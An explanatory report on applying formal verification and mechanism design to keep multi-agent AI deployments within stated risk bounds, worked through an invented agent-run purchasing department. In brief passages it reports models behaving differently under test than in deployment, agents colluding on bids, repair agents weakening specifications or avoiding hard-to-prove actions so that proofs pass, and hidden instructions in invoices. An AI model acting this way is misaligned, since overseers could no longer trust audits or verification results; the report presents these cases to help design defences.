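# Mechanism design and formal verification for keeping multi-agent AI systems within stated risk bounds

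## What a structural guarantee is

Companies have begun to give routine business to AI agents, which are programs that read a request, plan how to meet it, and then act by sending messages, searching records or moving money. When several agents deal with one another, the people responsible for them need some assurance that the group as a whole will stay within limits. That assurance usually comes from testing. Either of two older fields, formal verification and mechanism design, can supply a stronger kind, called a structural guarantee. It rests on the rules, permissions and incentives around the agents, and it holds for every behaviour its assumptions allow. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, uses mathematical proof to show that a system, as described, cannot break a rule. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules and payments under which participants do best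 for themselves by behaving as the designer wants.

### Agents, deployments and bounds

An agent here is a language model with tools and memory that chooses and carries out actions with limited human intervention. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots by a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A multi-agent deployment consists of two or more agents in use whose actions affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Agents can affect one another through direct messages or less directly, for example through a shared file. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents.

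A company can rewrite the permissions of its own agents, but it can only offer terms to another firm's agent.

A risk bound is a stated limit on an event, probability, loss or market outcome that the deployment must not exceed. "Our agents act responsibly" is not a risk bound, because nobody could tell when the agents had violated it.

A constructed example will carry the calculations from here on. Imagine a company that has turned its purchasing department over to agents. For each order, three supplier agents, each working for a different outside firm, submit bids. A buyer agent picks one. When the invoice arrives, an approver agent checks it, and a payer agent sends the money. The department handles 10,000 orders a month, and management has set three bounds:

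1. No payment above €10,000 goes out without a human signature.
2. At most one order in 10,000 ends in a wrong payment.
3. The price of an order never exceeds the second-lowest true cost among the three suppliers.

"True cost" means the least a supplier could accept without losing money on the order. If the three true costs are €80, €90 and €100, Bound 3 caps the price at €90. Honest competition would produce roughly the same price, since the cheapest supplier only has to undercut the next one.

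The invented department is somewhat ahead of real practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents.

### Guarantees and test evidence

Suppose the company runs its new department for a trial month, audits every payment and finds no mistakes in 10,000 orders. This doesn't establish that the department meets Bound 2. If each order has the same independent chance *p* of a wrong payment, the probability of a month with no mistakes is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That is about 37% when *p* is one in 10,000, and still about 13.5% when *p* is two in 10,000, twice what management allows.

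The trial shows that an outcome did not happen in these runs, whereas a structural guarantee shows that it cannot happen under stated assumptions. If any of those assumptions is false, the guarantee provides no assurance. But it covers behaviour nobody thought to test, and a sceptic can examine whether each assumption holds in the real deployment.

Moving language models from trial to daily use is unusually risky. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which models can behave differently depending on whether they face a test or a real deployment, which undermines any audit that the model can recognise as one. Developers also mostly test each system in isolation, which can hide failures that appear when systems interact. In a small experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5,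 an early OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Forty runs with an old model are weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads. But a more capable model would not obviously do better, because each copy followed its training correctly and the failure came from combining them.

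### Bound 1: an event that must never occur

Formal verification needs a system model and a specification. The system model is a formal description of the agents, tools and messages, with their possible states and steps. For a single purchase order, a crude model might track whether the invoice exceeds €10,000, whether the approver agent has cleared it, whether a human has signed it, and whether it has been paid. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 possible states. The specification is the risk bound written in a formal language that a program can check. For Bound 1, it rules out every state in which an invoice over €10,000 is paid but not signed by a human.

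A model-checking algorithm can then start from the initial state and follow every step that the system model permits. It either confirms that no path leads to a forbidden state or returns a counterexample, which is a path that does.

A first design for the purchasing department could easily fail this check. Say the approver agent requires a signature for large invoices, and the payer agent pays whatever the approver has cleared. The algorithm might return this path. A supplier agent sends an invoice for €9,000, which the approver clears without requiring a signature. The supplier then replaces the invoice with a "corrected" one for €12,000, and the payer pays the current version without a signature, even though every agent in the company has followed its instructions.

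Moving the check into the payment tool fixes this. The tool then refuses any transfer above €10,000 unless it holds a signature for that exact amount. After this change, the algorithm finds no bad path. The proof does not depend on the language models behaving sensibly or on suppliers' invoices being free of hidden manipulative instructions, because the system model lets the payer agent attempt any action.

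The proof does assume that the system model matches the real department. If the payer agent also has access to a company credit card, or if an agent can forge a signature, money can still leave the department even though the theorem is true.

### Bound 2: a frequency

Permissions do little to keep the system within Bound 2. A payment can be small and properly cleared but still wrong because the approver agent misread a delivery note. How often this happens depends on the language model and the invoices it receives, so someone has to measure it.

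Structure still helps in calculating the rate of wrong payments. Suppose one order in 200 arrives with a faulty invoice, and the approver misses one fault in 50. Wrong payments then occur at a rate of 1/200 × 1/50, or one in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. But suppose the company measured the approver on faults that its own staff invented, while real faults come from supplier agents built on the same language model as the approver. The approver may miss the kinds of mistakes those agents tend to make. If it misses one in five of them, the rate rises to one in 1,000, ten times the limit. Any guarantee for Bound 2 therefore combines a provable calculation with estimated inputs.

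### Bound 3: a number that only the suppliers know

A payment tool can compare a price with €10,000 but not with a supplier's true cost, because that figure is in the supplier's own books. Checks inside the company cannot solve this problem. Economists developed mechanism design for this situation, and MAA (2007) defines it as the art of formulating the rules of a game to achieve a specific outcome.

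A mechanism is a set of rules that determines outcomes, payments and penalties from agents' reports and actions. The designer expects every agent with private information to report whatever benefits it most, and so looks for an incentive-compatible mechanism, in which each agent's best choice is to report honestly and to obey where the rules require it.

A simple candidate for Bound 3 is a rule that gives the order to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. If the suppliers with costs of €80, €90 and €100 bid honestly, the cheapest wins and receives €90. It cannot gain by lying, because its own bid decides only whether it wins, not how much it receives. Bidding €85 would change nothing, and bidding €95 would lose it an order worth €10 in profit. The supplier with a cost of €90 could win the order by bidding €75, but it would then receive €80 and lose €10. Honesty is the best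 choice for each supplier whatever the others bid. When all three are honest, the price equals the second-lowest true cost, so the company keeps its bound without auditing anyone.

The argument assumes that each supplier agent seeks its own firm's profit, understands the rules well enough to act on them, and acts alone. The last condition is the most fragile. If the two more expensive suppliers agree to bid €120 each, the cheapest wins and is paid €120, although the second-lowest true cost is still €90. The winner now makes €40 instead of €10 and can share the gain with the other two.

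The three bounds need different tools because they depend on different things. The company controls the payment tool that determines whether Bound 1 holds. It can observe the errors behind Bound 2, but only by sampling. It neither controls nor observes the costs in Bound 3, so it has to rely on incentives. These tools are not interchangeable. A fine for dishonest bidding will not stop an unsigned transfer, and even a flawless proof about signatures will not correct an inflated price of €120.

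### Origins: robots, fish markets and auctions

The idea of keeping programs in order by limiting what each may do is much older than language models. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers mobile robots that share a building but have different programmers. One person could not realistically program every robot, since robots would come and go. Letting the robots negotiate each encounter, or appeal to a central arbiter, risked swamping them with negotiations. As a middle course, the paper proposes social laws, which are restrictions fixed in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path.

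Their simplest result is a small example of a structural guarantee. The robots move on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, one square per time step. Traffic Law 1 requires every robot to keep moving along a single snaking loop that visits every square. Since all the robots move around the loop at the same pace, they stay the same distance apart and cannot collide. Each robot reaches any target within a number of steps proportional to *n*², but its route can be very indirect. On a ten-by-ten grid, a robot whose target lies one square behind it on the loop must travel 99 squares to get there. A more elaborate law, with one-way lanes and first-come priority at junctions, allows far more efficient routes, but it assumes that robots can sense their immediate neighbours.

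Both laws also depend on every programmer obeying them. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that when different designers build the agents, some laws might look irrational to them. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the temptation to disobey with a shared workspace where agents must return every tool to its storage area, but one designer builds an agent that maximises its own performance regardless of that rule.

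Research on electronic institutions instead placed software between the agents. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues explain the idea using the Spanish fish market, where sellers deliver, buyers register, an auction follows and payment comes last. In the electronic version, an agent enters each of these scenes in a role, such as buyer, that determines which messages it may send. The rules don't cover its reasons for bidding or staying silent. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues built *AMELI*, a program that mediates all the agents' interactions and enforces the institution's rules. It is an early system similar to the monitors that screen agents' actions today.

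Economists had meanwhile worked on the problem of self-interest directly. VoxEU (2007) traces mechanism design to Leonid Hurwicz, who asked in the 1960s how a planner should decide when the relevant information is spread among many people. Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson extended the theory in the 1970s, and the three shared the 2007 economics prize for laying its foundations (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

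The two traditions can be combined in a single design, as Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) show in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*. Their model lists the actions open to each agent in each state, and a social law removes some of them. The designer uses logical formulas to state the properties that the restricted system should have. Each agent loses something for every action it gives up, and only the agent knows how much. The designer therefore buys the restrictions at auction, under payment rules that make it best for each agent to report its loss honestly, and selects the law with the greatest expected value after payments. This partly explains why a selfish agent would accept the law. However, the designer must assume that an agent loses the same amount for every action it gives up, and must know the probability distribution of each agent's losses,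 which is difficult if another firm has only recently deployed the agent.

### The turn to whole systems

AI safety research came to these questions late because it had focused on the behaviour of single models. Hammond and colleagues helped shift attention to multi-agent systems by dividing their failures into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

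Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal, as with the two driving models. In the purchasing department, an approver agent might clear an amount in dollars and a payer agent might send the same figure in euros. Conflict arises when agents have different but overlapping goals and reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. For example, supplier agents might flood the buyer agent with revised bids until every order is late, which benefits none of them. Collusion is cooperation where the rules call for competition, as with the €120 bids. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where adopting adaptive pricing software raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. That software was far simpler than a language model, and the collusion is inferred from prices, though the inference is strong.

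The division is useful because the remedies differ. A clear rule may be enough to fix miscoordination, since agents that share a goal have no motive to break a common convention. Conflict calls for changing what the agents stand to gain. Collusion is harder for the designer to address because it removes the assumption that each agent acts alone, which the simple auction for Bound 3 relied on.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a network of specialised agents, none of them capable of everything. They want safety work to cover the network as well as its members. Their first layer of defence is the design of the market in which the agents trade, with gated connections to the outside world, deposits that misbehaving agents forfeit, and automatic halts. The other layers are requirements on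 individual agents, monitoring and regulation. They also see an advantage in the multi-agent setting, because an overseer can inspect and regulate transactions between agents more easily than the inner workings of one large model. Pierucci and colleagues continue this programme by asking which environments make compliance an agent's best response.

Much of this remains a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues intend their framework for large future networks, and they expect no single layer to be enough. The combination is robust only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. They discuss formal verification briefly, saying that it remains of interest but that the complexity of modern agent systems is a practical obstacle.

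## Turning a risk bound into a checkable statement

Before a model checker can verify the rule "no payment above €10,000 goes out without a human signature", someone has to rewrite it as a formal specification, and any mistake in the rewriting carries over into the proof. The five steps in rewriting it are to name the harmful event, decide what a program can observe of it, choose the kind of bound, write the formula, and test the formula.

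### Naming the event and finding it in the records

The event in Bound 1 is easy to define, but Bound 2 takes more thought because a "wrong payment" might mean paying the wrong firm, paying the wrong amount, or paying twice for the same goods. Management has to decide what counts, since each definition gives a different error rate.

The event must also leave a trace that a program can read. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives an example in which a bank logs every transaction, with its customer and amount, and every report that classifies a transaction as suspicious. One rule requires a report within three time units of any transaction above $2,000. The rule does not depend on whether the customer has done anything wrong, because no log entry could show that.

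In the purchasing department, the payment tool can log each payment's amount, order number and signatures as the payment is made. An audit may reveal a wrong payment only weeks later. The log never includes suppliers' true costs, so it can't be used to check Bound 3, which requires mechanism design.

The next choice is the kind of bound. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) separates safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Bound 1 is a safety property, but Bound 2 limits a probability and needs a different notation. A department that paid nobody would keep both bounds, so a useful specification also includes a liveness property, such as that the department eventually pays every valid invoice.

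### A rule that must always hold

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for describing how true-or-false facts change as a system runs. In LTL, Bound 1 becomes:

G(pay_over_10k → signed)

The formula reads "always, if a payment over €10,000 goes out, then a human has signed". The G stands for "globally" and means that whatever is inside the brackets must hold at every moment. The two names are propositions, each either true or false at a given moment. The arrow means "if, then", in a narrower sense than in conversation. An "if, then" statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so this one is true at any moment when no large payment goes out, whether or not anyone has signed.

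Other common operators are F for "eventually", X for "in the next state" and U for "until". The same rule can also be written as ¬F(pay_over_10k ∧ ¬signed), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". This reads "it never happens that a payment over €10,000 goes out and nobody has signed". A program can check that the two formulas are semantically equivalent, which *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines as being satisfied by exactly the same runs.

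An author might prefer "no payment until a signature", (¬paid) U signed, but the standard "until" also requires the signature to come eventually, so an order that the human rejects would violate the rule. The names also need precise definitions. "Signed" has to mean that a human has signed for this exact amount, or a supplier could swap the invoice after the signature and the formula would still hold.

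### A limit on a probability

Bound 2 needs probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL:

P≤0.0001 [F wrong_payment]

This means "the probability that a wrong payment eventually happens is at most 0.0001". P stands for probability, the number after it is the limit, and the square brackets hold the event. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, whereas a PCTL formula is true or false of a state, depending on the total probability of the runs from that state in which the event occurs.

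The meaning of "eventually" depends on where the run ends. If the system model covers a single order, the formula expresses Bound 2. If it covers a month of 10,000 orders, the same formula allows only a 0.0001 chance of any wrong payment that month. A department that exactly met Bound 2 would have only a 37% chance of a month with no wrong payments, as in the trial example. The monthly version requires a 99.99% chance, which means an error rate of about one in 100 million orders. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines safety properties over finite runs, since an agent's plan has a last step.

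Related logics express what a coalition of agents can bring about. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests language models on writing specifications in these logics.

### How two small payments defeat Bound 1

Suppose the company adds a second payer agent, and a supplier bills an €18,000 order in two halves. Each agent receives and pays a €9,000 invoice. At each payment, "pay_over_10k" is false, so the "if, then" statement is true. The formula holds at every moment, yet the company has paid €18,000 without a signature. This can happen without either agent plotting anything, since a supplier that delivers in two shipments might well send two invoices.

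The formula matches management's sentence, so the flaw is in the sentence itself. Management wanted to limit the total that could be paid out on one order without human review, but wrote a limit on single payments.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this pattern a Cumulative Sum Violation: actions that each comply with a policy cross one of its thresholds together. In its example, three purchases of $90 each respect a $100 limit per purchase but add up to $270, above a daily limit of $250. The remedy is to introduce a fact that no single step contains. For Bound 1 that fact is the running total per order:

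G(total_over_10k → total_signed)

The rule "Always, if the payments on an order add up to more than €10,000, then a human has signed for the total" still lets the first €9,000 go out unsigned. The second payment would bring the total to €18,000, so the tool holds it until someone signs for that amount. Half the money has gone by then, and management may want the signature sooner. Counting the order's full value from the moment the buyer agent places it would achieve this.

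LTL has no arithmetic, so another program has to compute the sum and supply the result as a true-or-false fact. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extends a temporal logic with operators like those in database queries, so the formula can include the sum. An example in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu) requires each user's withdrawals over a 30-day window to total less than 10,000. This still allows a user to withdraw 9,999 on day 1 and again on day 31, because the two withdrawals fall in different windows.

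Unlike the old rule, the new one also needs a shared record of each order's completed payments, payments in progress and the amount a human has signed for. Every payment must go through this record, whichever agent requests it. But if both payer agents check the record at the same instant, each will find a total of zero, treat €9,000 as acceptable and pay it.

To prevent this, the tool must reserve an amount in the record before releasing any money. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a payment protocol that follows this order. Its example is a procurement agent with limits of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. For a payment of $3,800, the system checks the policy, reserves the amount, and then uses up a single-use authorisation.

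### Testing the formula

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests two properties of a formula without human judgement. The formula is satisfiable if at least one run fulfils it, and non-trivial if at least one run also breaks it. These tests catch contradictions and formulas that are always true, but the flawed version of Bound 1 passes both.

Examples are more revealing. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes judging a specification by soundness, meaning that it accepts correct behaviour, and completeness, meaning that it rejects incorrect behaviour. For the invented department, a few test cases might look like this:

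| What happens | Formula on single payments | Formula on the order's total | What management wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of €9,000, unsigned | allowed | allowed | allow |
| One payment of €12,000, unsigned | ruled out | ruled out | rule out |
| Two payments of €9,000 on one order, unsigned | allowed | ruled out | rule out |
| A human signs for €18,000, then two payments of €9,000 | allowed | allowed | allow |
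| Two orders of €9,000 from one supplier on one day, unsigned | allowed | allowed | undecided |

The last row repeats the split one level up, and logic cannot settle it because, as Lahiri points out, only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

Experts also miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty result always satisfied it. Automated tests that altered correct outputs exposed the gap.

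### How well language models translate rules

Few people can write temporal logic, but delegating the job to a language model is risky because its translation can be valid and still describe the wrong problem. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tests models on translating English descriptions of planning problems, such as restacking blocks, into PDDL, a formal language for specifying a starting state and a goal. An algorithm then checks whether the translation represents the same problem as a reference answer. Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but the right problem in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

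Those models date from 2024, and a significant share of their errors came from ignoring the definitions in the prompt, for instance by adding object types that weren't defined. Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems and let each model revise its answer up to twice. The final answers had the right meaning in 93% to 98% of cases for GPT-5.5, all cases for Opus 4.7, and 27% to 42% of cases for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the sample is much smaller than the original test set. But revision explains little of the gain, because GPT-5.5 already scored at least 93% on its first attempt.

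Rules about money tend to involve quantities and deadlines, where the evidence is much less reassuring. On problems with timing or numbers, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference answer in only 7% to 25% of cases, while the pipeline's own checks accepted at least 93%. The same problem can have several valid encodings, so a mismatch does not prove an error, and the experiment leaves the true accuracy very uncertain.

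Newcomb and Ochoa tested LTL directly. They gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, collected five attempts at each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Accuracy was lowest, at 17%, on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula amounted to "always, if neither condition holds, then override is permitted". When either condition holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is automatically true and doesn't prevent the override. Bound 1 failed to rule out the two €9,000 payments for the same reason.

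Another requirement, at 27%, was that the person who started a call could talk while everyone else could only listen. Many of the formulas covered only one of these roles. This is worrying for multi-agent deployments, where different agents usually have different permissions.

A formula with the correct logical structure can still refer to the wrong things. In *GinSign*'s 2025 comparison, two earlier translation systems got the logical structure right in 95% to 100% of cases, but they scored only 39% to 74% when each proposition also had to refer to the right item in the system. Tools that enforce syntax do little to prevent such errors. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of valid formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 93%, but only about 40% had the right meaning.

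A wrong specification therefore creates false assurance. The model checker returns the same confirmation whether or not the formula matches what management meant, and a reader who sees the word "verified" has less reason to look again. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in their review of 38 studies, but their main evidence is the older Planetarium result, and they give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. The 2026 experiments suggest that simple rules are now a smaller problem, but that numbers, exceptions and multiple roles remain hard, and most payment policies contain all three.

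### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to ask the author clarifying questions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from one request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The same approach could work for formulas, but it would produce questions only where the candidates differ. If every candidate for Bound 1 limits only single payments, they all allow the split order, and the system never asks management about it.

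Breaking a rule into parts makes errors easier to locate. NL2Spec, an earlier tool that Newcomb and Ochoa describe, lists which phrase of the requirement became which piece of the formula, so the rule's author can correct one piece at a time. Quansah and Bonnah have their model write in an intermediate language with words such as "always" and "until", which a fixed program converts into symbols. This should help with a misplaced "until", but it doesn't help with Bound 1, where every part was right.

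Language models can also generate dozens of test cases like those in the table, including awkward ones in which agents split, merge or repeat payments, but a person still has to judge them. When Rosa and colleagues compared an AI critic's judgments of 24 translations with their own, the two agreed on 13. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, so a stronger model may do better, but agreement this close to chance doesn't justify removing the human reviewer.

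Agents that repair code until it passes a proof may also weaken the rule instead of fixing the program, because that is often easier. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by freezing the specification first. Humans write a small logical core for each domain, and agents extend it with formal descriptions of what each software command does. People audit a random 20% of these descriptions, and the library must accept three safe test programs and reject three unsafe ones. After these checks, other agents translate programs into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and repair them. They may change the code and add intermediate steps to the proof, but they cannot change the frozen specification.

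MAGS verified all 220 programs in its evaluation: 100 for graphics processors, 100 for computer terminals and 20 for robot arms. Independent security tests then found failures in 18 of the terminal programs. Most involved privileged access and simultaneous operations, which the frozen descriptions did not fully cover.

The robot programs passed their safety tests but at first did not preserve the intended function in any of the 20 tasks. The repair agents had often avoided any movement that was hard to prove safe. Adding conditions for task success raised the number to 11. In the purchasing department, comparable failures would be a verified payment tool that lets two simultaneous payments through and one that never makes a payment.

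Freezing a rule stops agents from weakening it, but also preserves any mistakes already in it. It is also expensive, averaging roughly $9 to $10 and 36 to 68 minutes per program, on top of the initial work on the specification.

### Harms that resist a formula

Some harms cannot be taken past the first two steps. Suppose a supplier agent tells the buyer agent that another customer is about to take the last of the stock. This could be a useful warning or a manipulation, depending on whether it is true, why the supplier agent sent it, and whether the buyer agent would have chosen differently with all the facts. The message log doesn't show any of these things. A formula could use a proxy, such as "the message mentions scarce stock", but that would block honest warnings and miss other kinds of manipulation.

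Designers can limit the consequences instead. The payment tool will not release more than €10,000 on one order without a signature, however persuasive the message is. But the person who signs may be relying on the approver agent's summary of the order. If that summary is misleading and the person signs, "total_signed" becomes true and the money goes out without violating the specification.

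## Checking a formal model of the agents before deployment

The next step after writing the specification is to build a system model that is small enough for the search to finish but complete enough for the result to apply to the real department.

### From local states to a search

Engineers describe each agent by its local states and the actions it can take in each. A payer agent handling one invoice might need only three local states: waiting, cleared to pay, and paid. Shared records also have states. For example, a human signature is either unused or used. The model keeps only what matters to the rule and leaves out almost everything about a real agent, including the text it has read.

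A combined state gives the local state of every component at one moment. Two payer agents with three local states each and one signature with two have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combined states. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to connect these states, called a concurrent game structure, in which every agent picks an action and the joint choice determines the next combined state. The signature example below uses a simpler variant in which the agents act one at a time in any order.

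Starting from the initial state, the algorithm lists every state one step away, then every new state one step from those, and so on, recording how it reached each one. The search must end because the number of states is finite. If the algorithm reaches a forbidden state, it traces the recorded steps back to the start and returns that path as the counterexample. If it visits every reachable state without finding a forbidden one, no run of any length can break the rule, because every run stays within those states.

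To check a formula about the order of events, the checker first translates it into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and tracks what the formula still requires. It then searches the system model and the automaton together. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but formulas used in practice tend to be short.

### Leaving the language model's choices open

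Nobody can write down the rule a language model uses to pick its next action. The formal model therefore usually lets the agent take any action its permissions allow, and the search follows all of them, as in the first check of the payment tool. AgentVerify, one of the systems Dantas and colleagues review, handles language models this way.

A proof of this kind therefore does not depend on how a company trained the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the same idea to a mathematical theory of agent programs. Its theorems hold for every function that could supply the model's replies, including the real model. The purchasing department could replace the language model behind its payer agent without repeating the check, as long as the permissions stayed the same.

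The alternative is to check one particular language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that queries the model for its action in every state it can reach and follows only that action. This makes the search much smaller and gives an exact answer, but the answer holds only for that model with those prompts and settings, so the check must be repeated after any update.

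Leaving the agent's choice open in the model can cause false alarms. Suppose management wants at most 50 open orders for the same item. The model allows the buyer agent to reorder indefinitely, so the checker reports a violation that the real agent might never commit. The engineers can then build a hard limit into the ordering tool or rely on measurements of the agent's behavior instead.

Liveness properties are harder to prove because an agent that is allowed to take any permitted action may also do nothing. The checker will therefore reject "the department eventually pays every valid invoice" unless the engineers add the assumption that agents eventually act. That assumption is about the language model's behaviour, and the proof can't establish it.

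### Two payments on one signature

In the hypothetical purchasing department, suppose a human signs for a payment of €12,000. The supplier agent sends the invoice twice, and the two copies reach different payer agents. The first draft of the payment tool treats each signature as single-use. It checks that the signature is unused, allows the payer agent to pay, and marks the signature as used when the payment goes out.

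The checker returns this counterexample:

| Step | First payer | Second payer | Signature | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | waiting | waiting | unused | €0 |
| 1. The tool checks the signature for the first payer | cleared | waiting | unused | €0 |
| 2. The tool checks the signature for the second payer | cleared | cleared | unused | €0 |
| 3. The first payer sends the money | paid | cleared | used | €12,000 |
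| 4. The second payer sends the money | paid | paid | used | €24,000 |

The last state violates the formula on the order's total, G(total_over_10k → total_signed), because nobody has signed for €24,000. This fault depends on timing, like the one in which the two payer agents read the shared payment record at the same instant. A test could easily miss it, because it appears only when the second request comes between the first check and the first payment. The search tries every order of steps, including this one, and reaches 9 of the 18 combined states.

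The engineers fix the tool by making it check the signature and mark it as used in one indivisible step. When they run the checker again, it reaches only five states: the initial state, two in which one payer agent holds the clearance, and two in which one payer agent has paid. None of these states breaks the rule, so the design passes.

The confirmation assumes that the real tool can make the step indivisible. A single database can do this, but two servers with separate copies of the signature list can't unless they coordinate. The repair also means that if a payer agent crashes after receiving clearance but before paying, the signature is used up and the invoice remains unpaid. The tool could release the signature after an hour, but it would first have to confirm that no money had left, or the invoice could still be paid twice.

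Faults of this type, called concurrency anomalies, are common in software. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) studies them in multi-agent language-model systems, including cases where one agent acts on information that another has already changed. Its detector works on recorded runs, whereas a model checker can find such faults before the system has run.

### What a coalition can bring about

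The searches so far test whether any combination of choices leads to a forbidden state. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, lets an engineer ask what a particular coalition can bring about. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F x means that the agents in coalition A have a joint strategy that makes x happen eventually, whatever everyone else does. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it may meet. The company might require:

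¬⟨⟨buyer, payer⟩⟩F(unsigned_payment)

"unsigned_payment" becomes true once a payment above €10,000 goes out without a human signature. The formula means the buyer and payer agents cannot guarantee such a payment by working together.

Suppose the payment tool does not require a signature for urgent orders, only the buyer agent can mark an order as urgent, and only the payer agent can pay it. Neither agent can force an unsigned payment alone, but together they can. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss this.

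To find the joint strategy, the checker works backwards from the states in which an unsigned payment has gone out. It repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the others do. It first adds the state in which a large order marked urgent awaits payment, since the payer agent can pay it. It then adds the state in which a large order is open but not marked urgent, since the buyer agent can mark it. Once the set stops growing, it contains exactly the states from which the coalition can force an unsigned payment, and the design fails if the initial state is one of them.

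Such a formula can be true even if the system can still violate the bound. Suppose the engineers let only the approver agent mark orders as urgent. The buyer and payer agents can then no longer force an unsigned payment, because the approver can always decline, so the formula is true. But the approver might mark an order as urgent by mistake, or because an invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the payer agent could then pay it unsigned. Since management wants Bound 1 to hold always, the right check is the ordinary search over all paths, which amounts to treating everyone in the system as one coalition.

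Coalition formulas are more useful when the system must leave some route to the event. If a human finance director may waive the signature in an emergency, the search over all paths will always find a violation. The company can still require that the agents cannot force an unsigned payment against the director's will. It can also specify abilities that the agents should have. For example, ⟨⟨approver, payer⟩⟩F(invoice_paid) means that these two agents can get an invoice paid however the suppliers behave. Unlike the liveness property above, this one can hold even if an agent might choose to do nothing, because it requires only that the agents be able to get the invoice paid.

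Strategy logic extends ATL by naming strategies, so that one formula can compare several. Checking auction rules requires such a comparison, because the formula must state that no supplier would gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

Several model checkers support these logics. MCMAS handles ATL and formulas about what agents know, and its variant MCMAS-SLK handles strategy logic. *VITAMIN* (2024) presents a modular tool that selects a checking method to suit the chosen model and logic. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) reports that the tool supports 12 logics but still describes it as a prototype. STV specialises in models where agents see only part of the system.

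People have rarely applied these methods to language-model agents. Of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only two verify multi-agent systems, and both merge the agents into one automaton without using ATL. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that uses such logics to check whether language-model agents follow negotiation protocols. It uses lighter checks on individual messages because a full search would be too slow for a live system.

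### What no algorithm can decide

When every agent sees the whole combined state, checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the combined model and the formula. Checking an ATL* formula, which allows any LTL formula after the coalition, takes far longer in the worst case. According to Dantas and colleagues, this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

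Deployed agents do not see the whole state. The buyer agent remembers its own earlier messages but does not know what the approver has read. For agents with partial information and perfect memory, ATL model checking is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every system model and formula. Dima and Ţiplea published the first proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011), after researchers had long repeated the result without one.

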